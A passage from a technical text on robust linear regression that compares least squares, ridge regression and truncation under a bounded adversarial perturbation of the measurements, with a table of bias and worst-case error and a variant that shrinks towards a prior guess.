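The sensitivity falls to (1 − b/w)/σ_min ≈ 6.0, so the attacker can shift the estimate by at most 0.60 instead of 1.00. The bias along v_max is negligible here, but in larger problems we should add up the squared biases over all directions. If we know only that ‖s‖ ≤ R, we can use R in place of w.

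Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, give a way to choose λ without a fixed tolerance. For Gaussian data and attacks on the inputs after the regression has been fitted, they prove that ridge regression with λ equal to the squared budget comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error under attack. We can apply this by treating the measurements as inputs and one component of s as the output. If the component along v_min has standard deviation τ and the random noise is negligible, the rule gives λ = ε²/τ² for that direction, which is 0.04 when τ = 0.5.

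They also consider a defender who limits the error on clean data. The best λ, again up to constant factors, is then the smaller of ε²/τ² and the largest value that keeps the error within that limit. In the example, the limit gives the smaller value, so λ stays at 0.0067.

The last two columns of the table give the largest total error under attack for each of these choices. The final column is for the line (1, −1), whose component along v_min is 1.41, well outside the assumed range.

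| Estimator | Bias if the component is 0.5 | Largest shift | Total if the component is 0.5 | Total if it is 1.41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| least squares | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ridge, λ = 0.0067 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.17 |
| ridge, λ = 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.33 |
| truncation | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 1.41 |

If we care only about the total error and trust the limit of 0.5, truncation is the best choice in the table. If the limit is wrong, truncation is the worst and plain least squares is the best. Ridge regression ranks between them in both cases, so it suits an experimenter who is unsure about the size of the weak component.

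A good prior guess s₀ reduces the bias without raising the sensitivity. Replacing the penalty with λ‖s − s₀‖² shrinks the estimate towards s₀ instead of zero, so the bias depends only on how far s is from s₀. For the line (1, −1) with s₀ = (0.8, −0.8) and λ = 0.0067, the bias falls from 0.57 to 0.11 and the largest total error from 1.17 to 0.71.
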